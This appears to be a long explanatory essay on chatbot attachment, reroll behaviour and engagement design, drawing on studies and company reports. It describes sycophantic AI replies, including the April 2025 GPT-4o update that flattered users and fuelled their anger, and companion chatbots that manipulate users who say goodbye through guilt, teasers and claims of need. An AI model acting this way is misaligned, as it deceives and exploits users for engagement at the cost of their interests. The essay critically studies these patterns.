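The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points on the Replika forum and by 13 on the ChatGPT one. This fits the idea that people bond more closely with a companion app, but the two events differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users got no such notice. Replika's change also ended a form of intimacy, and some users took it as a romantic rejection. By most accounts, GPT-5 was only colder and less flattering.

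These are also percentages of posts, not people, so the negative share can rise without anyone's feelings changing, for example if a hundred contented users stop writing and twenty angry ones start posting every day. De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users than the general population. He expects average users would react less strongly, though he suspects that the apps' design plays a part as well as their users' character.

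### What grief reveals about the bond

Some of the anger was surely ordinary annoyance. Ruth would be cross if OpenAI changed ChatGPT the night before her speech, as she would if a supermarket stopped selling her favourite bread. But when people say that a chatbot has become someone else, which nobody says of bread, and a newer model does not console them, they were probably attached to something more particular than a useful service. This is good evidence for distress at separation, one of the four functions, at least among the people who posted.

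*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people with ChatGPT companions try to preserve the relationship through model updates. Some write instructions telling the new model how to behave, and others move their companion to a different company's platform. Rob's companion, Lani, runs on a system he wrote himself, which uses several language models at once. These people seem to be attached to a personality and a shared history that another model can carry on if it imitates the first one well enough.

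In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of people who had lost a chatbot companion. They found that users' responses depended on how human they thought the companion was, how much agency they attributed to it and how final they believed the loss to be. Belief about finality could make a large practical difference, because users have a reason to campaign for a companion's return if they think the company has silenced it, but can only mourn it if they think it has died.

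Grief alone doesn't show that the bond was harmful. A widow may grieve for a husband who made her life better. De Freitas told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se", and that it can bring a sense of security that makes people more resilient. Mike, who was heartbroken when the Soulmate app closed, might have been lonelier if he had never had Anne.

The mental health figures are more worrying, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers searched for terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", and did not assess anybody clinically. Some people who used these words may have been unwell before the update and turned to a chatbot for that reason. A sudden change could still be dangerous for people who are unwell, whatever the cause.

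Clinicians would need to know how long the distress lasts and whether it disrupts the person's life. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* proposes a name for the distress that follows when someone loses access to an AI, with particular attention to mental health apps. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests a narrower term, "AI attachment dysregulation", for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome, and leaves open whether it would add anything to what is already known about strong attachment, general dependence on AI and understandable grief. Reddit posts from a single month are not enough to answer that question, and they leave out people who depend heavily on a chatbot that has not changed yet.

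### The sale of Character.AI

De Freitas emphasises the risk that attached users become vulnerable to a company's decisions. They can also be vulnerable to its finances. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that the company behind the app filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells itself.

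Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November and a day later became the opening bidder for Character.AI's app and user data, at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret until a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale because of the danger to children's privacy. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

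On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both deals still need the court's approval. The hearing has moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

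Character.AI told users that they would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". It denied that it was selling their data to a data buyer, since the new owner would keep running the app. But it did not promise that the characters would behave as before, and the new owner will also acquire the AI models. Replika's users also kept their accounts in 2023, but many still felt that their companion had gone.

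The company also said that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would pass to Smirks and Pangs. This answers part of the attorneys general's objection, but those users will presumably lose their characters, and some may be as attached to them as Vera is to Teddy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues expect endings like this to become more common as governments require companies to protect vulnerable users. They report that no platform has yet designed a way for such a relationship to end.

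## Is regenerating a reply like playing a slot machine?

Attachment may explain why Vera kept going back to Teddy, but it cannot explain why Ruth pressed the regenerate button five more times when she already had a good joke. People usually explain this by comparing the button to a slot machine. Both offer unpredictable rewards, but they differ in what a person loses on a failed attempt and what they have at the end.

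### Schedules of reinforcement

The psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disc could release food. He and Charles Ferster published an account of the results in 1957. The rule for which actions release food, called a schedule, can depend on the number of actions (a ratio schedule) or on time (an interval schedule), and either kind can be fixed or variable.

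| Schedule | What brings the reward | Everyday example | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of actions | A free coffee after nine paid ones | Fast bursts, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of actions | A slot machine | Fast and steady, with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | Looking for a bus that comes every half hour | Slow at first, faster as the time approaches |
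| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | Checking for a friend's reply | Slow and steady |

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the finding that variable-ratio schedules produce more persistent behaviour than fixed ones. The behaviour also takes longer to fade once the rewards stop, a process psychologists call extinction. For example, if a lamp has always come on at the first click, you go and get a new bulb after two failed clicks. If it has only ever worked about one time in five, two failed clicks are almost no evidence that anything has changed, so you keep clicking.

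The regenerate button fits this pattern fairly well, since getting a good reply depends on how many times you press, not how long you wait. Strictly, a constant chance on every press is a random-ratio schedule, which is closely related. But Skinner's hungry pigeons had little else to do in the box and could always use another pellet, while Ruth needed only one opening joke and had the rest of a speech to write.

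### Reward prediction error

A schedule describes when rewards come. Researchers explain how each reward affects the next press using the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a good reply is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and each press has a 20% chance of a good one, so the expected reward is 0.2. A good reply then gives an error of 1 − 0.2, or +0.8, and a bad one gives 0 − 0.2, or −0.2. The good reply is therefore four times as surprising, which may be why people remember one good reply better than four bad ones.

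In simple models of learning, a person adjusts their expectation by some fraction of each error. If the fraction is a tenth, a hit raises Ruth's expectation from 0.20 to 0.28 and a miss lowers it to 0.18. Since misses are four times as common, the errors cancel out over many presses (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0), and her expectation stays around 0.2. Prediction errors alone would therefore give her an accurate idea of the button. Her expectation would become too high if she learned more from hits than from misses. If she adjusted twice as much after a hit, she would end up treating a 20% chance as about 33%.

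Some of the brain cells that release dopamine fire in a pattern much like a prediction error. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these cells in monkeys that were receiving juice. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly, hardly responded when a signal had fully predicted it, and went quiet when the predicted juice failed to arrive. In 2003, Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz reported that the cells' activity also built up while the monkeys waited, most strongly when the chance of juice was 50%. Other researchers have argued that this build-up is a by-product of averaging prediction errors over many trials.

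If the 2003 finding applied to chatbots, which is a large assumption, regenerating jokes would be most compelling when the chatbot succeeded about half the time. One measure of uncertainty, the variance, is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. It is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, 0.16 at 20% and about 0.05 at 95%. The pull of the regenerate button would therefore weaken as models improved past that halfway point, unless users raised their standards just as fast.

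### Near misses and losses disguised as wins

Slot machines also produce near misses, which are losses that look almost like wins, such as two cherries and a lemon. In a 2009 experiment by Luke Clark and colleagues, people found near misses more unpleasant than other losses. When they had chosen the target picture themselves, near misses also increased their desire to keep playing. A near miss doesn't help a player predict the next spin, because the odds stay the same.

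A near miss from a chatbot can be useful. If Ruth gets a joke with a promising set-up and a weak ending, she can keep the set-up and write a better ending, or ask for ten endings. If she only regenerates the reply, she discards the set-up along with the ending.

A loss disguised as a win is a payout smaller than the bet. In an example from *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026), a player bets 20 cents across many lines of a slot machine and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine still plays celebratory noises. Thomas reports that the body responds to such a result much as it does to a real win.

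The chatbot equivalent would be a reply that feels like progress but leaves the user worse off. Jokes seldom do this, because Ruth can tell within seconds whether she finds one funny. A contract clause is riskier because it may read well but contain a mistake that takes longer to fix than the clause took to write, and the user will be pleased with it until the mistake is found.

### How much is another press worth?

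If each press has a 20% chance of producing a good reply, the first good one takes five presses on average (1 ÷ 0.2). Many people would need more, and about one in nine would still have no good reply after ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%). The eleventh press is no more likely to work than the first, and believing that it is "due" is the gambler's fallacy.

Unlike the person who sets a slot machine's odds, Ruth doesn't know her chance of success, so she should become less hopeful as the failures mount. Suppose she thinks her prompt is equally likely to be decent, with a 20% chance of success per press, or poor, with a 2% chance. Her first press then has an 11% chance of working. A decent prompt would fail ten times in a row only 11% of the time, while a poor one would do so 82% of the time. After ten failures, the prompt is probably poor, and the chance that the next press will work has dropped to about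 4%. A long run of bad replies is therefore a reason to stop pressing and change something, whereas the gambler's fallacy would lead her to think a good reply had become more likely.

Quality usually comes in degrees, so a better question is how good the best of several replies will be. Suppose the quality of replies to one prompt follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average the best reply is expected to be.

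| Replies so far | Expected best | Average gain per extra reply since the row above | Chance that one more beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | – | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 | 6% |

The first few presses are well worth making, but the returns then fall quickly. Going from eight replies to sixteen adds less than going from one to two. The last column follows from symmetry, because each of five replies has the same one-in-five chance of being the best.

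When Ruth pressed five more times after her fourth joke, she had a 56% chance of finding one better than any of the first four (five of the nine jokes came after the fourth, so 5 ÷ 9). Her decision was quite reasonable, though the expected improvement from reading five more jokes was only about 0.46 standard deviations. The benefit of pressing again also depends on how good her current joke was. If it was one standard deviation above average, one more press would improve on it by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, counting the presses that bring no improvement. If it was two above, the average improvement would be less than 0.01.

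These calculations assume that each reply is an independent draw, which may not be true of every chatbot. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's regenerate option tended to make the new answer deliberately different from the old one. That might help Ruth, who has no use for the same joke twice, but it would be a poor way to check the answer to a physics question, because a correct first reply might push the second towards a mistake.

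### Changing the prompt

Pressing the button again takes another sample from the same distribution, whereas changing the prompt can move the distribution. If Ruth had told ChatGPT about her colleague's long feud with the office photocopier, and this raised the average joke by one standard deviation, her first new joke would on average be as good as the best of four old ones. The best of four new jokes would be as good as the best of nearly thirty old ones, so adding that detail might save her 25 presses.

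The size of that shift is invented, but real users do improve their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts each at reproducing a picture with one of OpenAI's image generators. To separate skill from luck, the researchers ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results. Among people using DALL-E 3, the newer model, the trend from the first attempt to the tenth was a modest improvement of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. That figure can't be used directly in the table above, because the standard deviation includes variation across people and pictures. But the prompts' average results improved, which regenerating replies to the same prompt cannot achieve.

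People using DALL-E 3 got closer to their targets than people using DALL-E 2. About half of that advantage came from the better model itself, and the other half came from how people adapted their prompts to it, whereas slot machine players have nothing comparable to learn.

The same experiment shows how random rewards can mislead people. When a prompt happened to produce a better image than it usually would, participants wrote a longer next prompt that stayed closer to the lucky one and more often contained it word for word. They could not tell that the image was a fluke. Skinner described something similar in pigeons that received food at set times whatever they did. Some began to turn in circles or toss their heads, apparently because they happened to be doing so when food arrived. A person who believes that "please" or capital letters make a prompt work may have learned it in the same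 way.

This is good evidence that lucky results affect what people try next, but it can't show that luck keeps them trying, because Jahani and colleagues required ten attempts from everyone. The study also excluded anyone who submitted the same prompt five or more times in a row, which is the behaviour that most resembles playing a slot machine.

### Four "dark addiction patterns"

In 2025, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon presented *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The paper was an early attempt to list the features that might make chatbots addictive. Shen and colleagues summarise its four patterns as non-deterministic replies, immediate and visual presentation of replies, notifications, and empathetic and agreeable replies.

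Because the same prompt can produce different replies, the regenerate button works something like a variable-ratio schedule, in which rewards come after an unpredictable number of tries. Notifications are closer to an interval schedule, since they depend on time passing rather than on effort. Empathetic replies appeal to users mostly by making them feel understood, which is a separate pull from variable rewards.

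Developers let chance into a model's choice of words because always picking the most likely word tends to produce dull, repetitive text. That randomness doesn't seem to be a dark pattern in itself, since a dark pattern steers users against their own interests. The term fits better when a company builds an interface that encourages people to keep regenerating replies after doing so has stopped being useful to them.

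Some evidence on immediate, visual presentation comes from *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site sometimes streamed a fresh answer as the model wrote it, and sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. Across the 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, a text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the same text more superficial, and more often called it incorrect, when it appeared all at once.

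Chen and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations for the effect of streaming words than a resemblance to spinning reels. Streaming may make it seem that more work went into the answer, or it may make the answer easier to follow. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Speed also affects how long people stay. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on Chai, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Adding one second of delay shortened the average conversation by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened it by 6%. Slot machines are fast too, but people also abandon slow websites and post office queues.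 These results show that delay discourages use, but they don't show that speed causes addiction.

### What heavy users say

In their study of Reddit entries, Shen and colleagues list 11 hooks that drew people into sustained use and nine design elements that contributed to it, and neither list includes randomness or regeneration. One might expect people who feel addicted to mention randomness if it were a strong hook. Among the entries that the researchers could assign to a type of addiction, people blamed customization in 32, the limitless nature of chatbots in 27, chatbots' agreeableness in 18 and instant feedback in only four. The remark that comes closest to describing randomness, "the variety of new responses you can get is unmatched", is from someone who was using AI to look things up.

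Silence on this point is weak evidence, because a gambler might also talk about excitement or money worries without mentioning a variable-ratio schedule. But Shen and Yoon had already proposed non-deterministic replies as a danger. The researchers drew on that work when they labelled the design elements, so they would probably have noticed if many people had complained about rerolling.

The Reddit users did describe something that is in some ways the opposite of a slot machine. Shen and colleagues call it the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. A genie that grants every wish provides a continuous schedule of rewards, one for every action, and once the user expects the reward, the prediction error is close to zero. The two accounts may still fit different moments. Someone writing a romance with a chatbot can be sure of getting the romance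 without knowing how the next scene will go.

### Flow and dark flow

People can lose track of time at a slot machine or a piano. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called full absorption in a task whose difficulty matches one's skill "flow". In a passage that Thomas quotes, he adds that the activity must give "clear clues as to how well one is performing". A pianist gets these clues by hearing every wrong note. Roulette players can be just as absorbed, and Csikszentmihalyi observed that they devise elaborate systems for predicting the wheel, but roulette involves no skill for the difficulty to match.

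Gambling researchers call this second kind of absorption "dark flow". In a 2014 interview, Csikszentmihalyi described "junk flow", which may begin as real flow but then becomes addictive instead of helping a person grow.

Thomas argues that vibe coding, which means having an AI write large amounts of complex code, often without intending to read it, can bring on dark flow. People get poor feedback on how well they are doing, because bugs may not show up until weeks later. It is also unclear what skill the task tests. People feel more in control than they are because they choose among options the AI gives them.

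Thomas's main example is the software developer Armin Ronacher, who wrote that he did not sleep when he first got hooked on Claude. He spent two months prompting it excessively and built many tools. He felt great about quite a few of them, then found that he never used them or that they didn't work as he had expected. Thomas compares these tools to losses disguised as wins, with a screen filling with code in place of the slot machine's celebratory noises.

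Ronacher's is one account, and he is an experienced developer who chose to write about an unusual spell of work. Coding agents have also improved a great deal since then, so more of what they build will run. That answers only half of his complaint, because a tool that works perfectly and that nobody opens is still a waste of an evening. (A later section covers measurements of whether AI makes programmers faster.)

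How much useful feedback people get depends on how they work. A developer who writes tests first and runs them after every change learns within seconds whether the code passes, which is perhaps clearer feedback than a novelist gets in a year. A developer who accepts 2,000 lines because they look impressive gets no feedback. Both may be equally absorbed, so absorption is a bad guide to whether the work is going well.

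Regenerating short replies seems less likely to produce dark flow than vibe coding does. A slot player can spin every few seconds without thinking, but Ruth had to read each joke and decide whether it was funny, which interrupts any trance. Flicking through generated pictures is probably closer to gambling, since you can judge a picture at a glance.

Slot machines and chatbots can also both offer an escape. In *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes compulsive players who neither expect nor particularly want to beat the machine, but play to retreat from a life that is hard to control. Some of the Reddit users sound similar. Escapism was a hook in 22 of the roleplay entries, and one person wrote of getting so caught up that "all my worries and problems are forgotten". For people like these, the slot machine comparison may be right for this reason, which a comparison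 of rewards alone would miss.

### What the player keeps

A gambler's result is the sum of every spin. If a machine pays back 90 cents per dollar on average, a hundred one-dollar spins have an expected cost of $10, and playing longer increases the expected loss. The maker has fixed the payback rate, and nothing the player learns will change it.

Ruth can keep the best joke she gets and use it on the night. The flat ones don't count against it, so regenerating never leaves her with a worse joke. She does lose time and perhaps some of her judgement, since by the ninth joke about retirement it may be hard to tell which ones are funny.

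This also gives her a natural reason to stop. She will open the speech only once, so a second opening joke is of almost no use to her, whereas a gambler can always spend another win and welcomes the hundredth jackpot nearly as much as the first. The reason to stop is much weaker in open-ended uses such as roleplay, where there is no final product and every good scene creates a use for another.

Regenerating a reply is more like playing a slot machine when each attempt costs money. Suppose an image generator charges five cents per picture, and one picture in five is good. A good picture costs 25 cents on average, but about one customer in nine will spend 50 cents without getting one. The company earns as much from a bad picture as from a good one, so it profits from misses as long as customers don't give up. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra attempt uses the company's computing power and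 brings in no money directly. Companies often charge for coding agents by the token, a small piece of text, and Ronacher complained of having wasted many tokens.

Customers who pay for credits still keep the good pictures and can write better prompts. But their mistakes cost money, and some will regenerate to justify what they have already spent, as gamblers do when they chase losses.

In some companion apps, users swipe sideways to see alternative replies. Swiping takes less effort than working out what was wrong with the last reply and saying so. This makes getting another reply the easiest option when changing the prompt would often be better.

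### Has anyone tested the unpredictability itself?

An experiment could test the comparison by giving two groups chatbots whose replies were equally good on average. One group would get replies of steady quality, and the other would get a mixture of poor and excellent ones. Researchers would count how often people in each group regenerated replies. They could then stop providing good replies and see which group gave up first, since slow extinction is characteristic of a variable-ratio schedule. No known experiment has done this.

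The closest experiment comes from Chai, a chatbot app. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave some of the app's users a system that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Over a 30-day test, this blend kept people more engaged than any of the three models alone, and more engaged than GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with several times as many parameters as the three combined.

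The slot machine theory would predict this result, but so would a simpler theory. The researchers credit the blend's success to the models' different strengths, because each reply builds on what the others have written and makes the conversation richer. Similarly, a dinner with three interesting guests is more engaging than a dinner with one, but not because of uncertainty about who will speak next. The experiment changed variety, quality and unpredictability together, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered.

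Irvine and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the opposite. They treated each regeneration as a sign that a user was dissatisfied, and trained a second model to predict which replies people would reject. For every message, the chatbot then wrote four candidate replies and showed the one that the second model rated least likely to be rejected. Users regenerated about 8% less often, and 25% more of them were still using the app after 30 days.

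If people came for the rerolling itself, reducing it should have driven them away. Retention rose instead, which suggests that most users regenerate because they want a better reply, and are happier when they get one straight away. But rerolling could still have a strong pull on a minority, and reply quality again improved at the same time, which may itself explain the rise in retention.

Irvine and colleagues also trained models on users' ratings, which ran from one to four stars. Steering the chatbot towards replies likely to get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while steering it towards four-star replies lengthened them by about 1%, which could be chance. Avoiding bad replies therefore mattered more than seeking excellent ones, whereas slot machines depend on players who tolerate many losses for an occasional big win. But 84% of the ratings were already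 four stars, so there may have been little room to increase the share of top-rated replies.

### When the machine seems to have a mind

An experiment with slot machine games suggests that the two pulls can combine, although they looked separate in the examples of Ruth's sister and her jokes. Fradera (2015), in *Slot machines are more addictive*, describes how Paolo Riva, Simona Sacchi and Marco Brambilla had students play at least one spin on an online slot machine, after which they could continue as long as they liked.

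Before playing, some students read that an algorithm determined the slot machine's payouts. Others read that the machine "can decide whether you will win or lose" whenever "she" wants, and that she might make fun of them or reward them. The students who read about "her" played significantly longer, often by a third or more, though playing time varied a lot within each group. In follow-up studies, the effect persisted even when students could exchange their remaining points for sweets or cash, which gave them a reason to stop.

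The researchers suggest that feeling socially connected to an object intensifies the emotions of winning and losing. The evidence for this is mixed. People who felt more fun and excitement did play longer, but in the largest study the human-like description did not increase those feelings. The players were also students, not regular gamblers. Schüll's compulsive players wanted to escape into a predictable process, so they might have found a teasing opponent off-putting.

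A chatbot needs no such introduction because it already writes in the first person and answers to a name. If a few sentences about "her" can prolong play on an ordinary slot machine, a companion that seems to choose its words might do more to keep someone swiping. Nobody appears to have tested this. One reason to doubt it is that rerolling a reply shows it to be one of many the software could have produced, which might spoil the sense that somebody meant it. Ruth went through nine jokes without a second thought, but she didn't ask for another version when ChatGPT wrote something kind about her sister.

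## Are chatbots designed to keep people talking?

The kind words about her sister helped keep Ruth typing, but OpenAI may not have chosen them for that purpose. Engagement design means product choices that increase how often or how long people use a service. Companies do add some features to retain users, such as a reward for logging in every day for a week. Other habits, such as taking the user's side, can be unintended results of training. Some of the pull also comes from a chatbot being good to talk to. Ruth would also keep talking to a friend who remembered last week's quarrel and asked how it ended, and nobody would call that engagement design.

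It is hard to tell from the outside why a chatbot asks a follow-up question. If it asks "What did she say then?", a product team may have told it to end on a question, people may have rewarded such questions during training, or the answer may be necessary for good advice.

### How training can reward agreement

A model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts those choices. The usual formula turns the scores of replies A and B, written r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

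P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because otherwise the chatbot may produce strange text that happens to score well.

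Raters can introduce a preference for agreement even though the formula has no term for it. Suppose they read two equally good replies to someone describing a quarrel, and 60% prefer the one that takes that person's side. The reward model will learn to score that reply about 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4.

The last stage can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best-scoring compromise multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β). A chatbot that originally took the user's side half the time would do so 60% of the time with a β of 1, but 98% of the time with a β of 0.1.

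Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and developers can tell raters to score flattery lower. Still, the calculation explains how a model can develop sycophancy without anyone wanting it. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the model's answers less accurate or its advice worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such failure followed an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

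The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. On this account, the problem came more from ordinary users' approval than from the main training signal. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

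Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, and OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

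Nothing in this account suggests that anyone set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. But OpenAI judged the trial by users' ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. A company that keeps whichever version does best on such measures can end up with an engaging product without planning to.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One source was a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models told 51% of these writers they were not at fault.

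The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half the chatbots were sycophantic, endorsing people's actions about as often as commercial models did. People who talked with a sycophantic chatbot came away about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read an invented dispute and a single reply gave similar results.

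If ChatGPT had called her sister unreasonable, Ruth might have enjoyed the conversation more and been slower to phone her. The sycophantic chatbots also mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. A friend who wants Ruth to make up with her sister will eventually ask how the sister saw it.

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't track whether they did. Someone who leaves a conversation feeling vindicated may think less of the advice later, if they lose a friend because they didn't apologize. But users give a thumbs-up within seconds, so a company that trains on those ratings will learn that they liked the advice and miss any later regret.

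### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps provide a more direct test of whether chatbots discourage people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges of small talk. They collected and classified 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app.

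Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other answers implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described it physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative answers.

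The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives averages from both studies.

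| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the multiple is that large only because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral goodbye. The most effective message kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

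When Jessie had "one more thing" to say, people stayed out of curiosity. The more forceful messages made some people angry enough to write back, though not to stay much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt didn't either, perhaps because they had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. After Jessie described grabbing one person's arm, that person offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

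The teaser, which was the most effective message, did not make people more likely to say they would quit the app. Neither did the complaint about leaving too soon, but the other three messages did. A company that tested all five and tracked its figures would therefore keep the teaser, and would see few complaints from users to warn it that anything was wrong.

These results don't show that the apps' makers wrote or requested the manipulative replies. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and a model trained on a great deal of romantic fiction may well produce a lover who holds someone's arm to stop them from leaving. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. De Freitas and colleagues take that record as a sign that a company's intentions matter. This is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others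 in more than its intentions.

A chatbot can use a goodbye tactic only when the user says goodbye. In the study's data from real conversations, people did so in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of chats with two newer companions. The figure rose above half in the longest conversations, so the people most exposed to these tactics are those who already talk the most.

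### Features that somebody had to choose

Screenshots users have posted show Character.AI warning people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". The warning is part of the app's interface, so somebody at the company had to write or approve it. That makes it better evidence of intent than anything a character might say in a conversation, because a chatbot's replies come out of training.

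The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, lists making users feel guilty for leaving as one of 37 dark patterns. For *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) started with patterns that researchers had already described in websites, games and social media, worked out which could apply to chatbots, and grouped them by the kind of risk they pose.

| Category | Examples |
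|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Sharing data by default; making an account hard to delete |
| Informationally misleading design | Claiming to be a therapist; presenting one side of a question |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Teasers, daily streaks and variable rewards |
| False social and emotional connection | Pretended feelings, sycophancy and guilt about leaving |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Pressure to upgrade; unclear advertising |

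Joshi and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern even if nobody intended it, so their list includes mistakes such as invented facts. They give real examples of some patterns, such as Replika's rewards for logging in every day of the week. For others, they describe only what could happen, and they say they have no evidence, for instance, that companies single out users at vulnerable moments. The list helps readers know what to look for, but it can't show how common each pattern is.

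One of their examples is the message ChatGPT sometimes shows during a long session to suggest a break. In the version they reproduce, "keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to stop is a line of small text that reads "This was helpful".

They also note that ChatGPT and Claude often end a reply with a question or a suggested next step. Whether this is manipulative depends on what the question is for. If Ruth asks for help with her speech and ChatGPT asks how long she has to speak, her answer will improve the result. But ChatGPT has also ended replies by hinting at more information and offering to reveal it, when it could have just included it. This is the same trick as Jessie's "one more thing", and it probably works for the same reason.

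Memory is harder to classify. It helps Ruth not to have to explain who her sister is every time, and she would expect any friend to remember. But each detail ChatGPT remembers makes it a little harder for her to switch to a chatbot that knows nothing about her. OpenAI has found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

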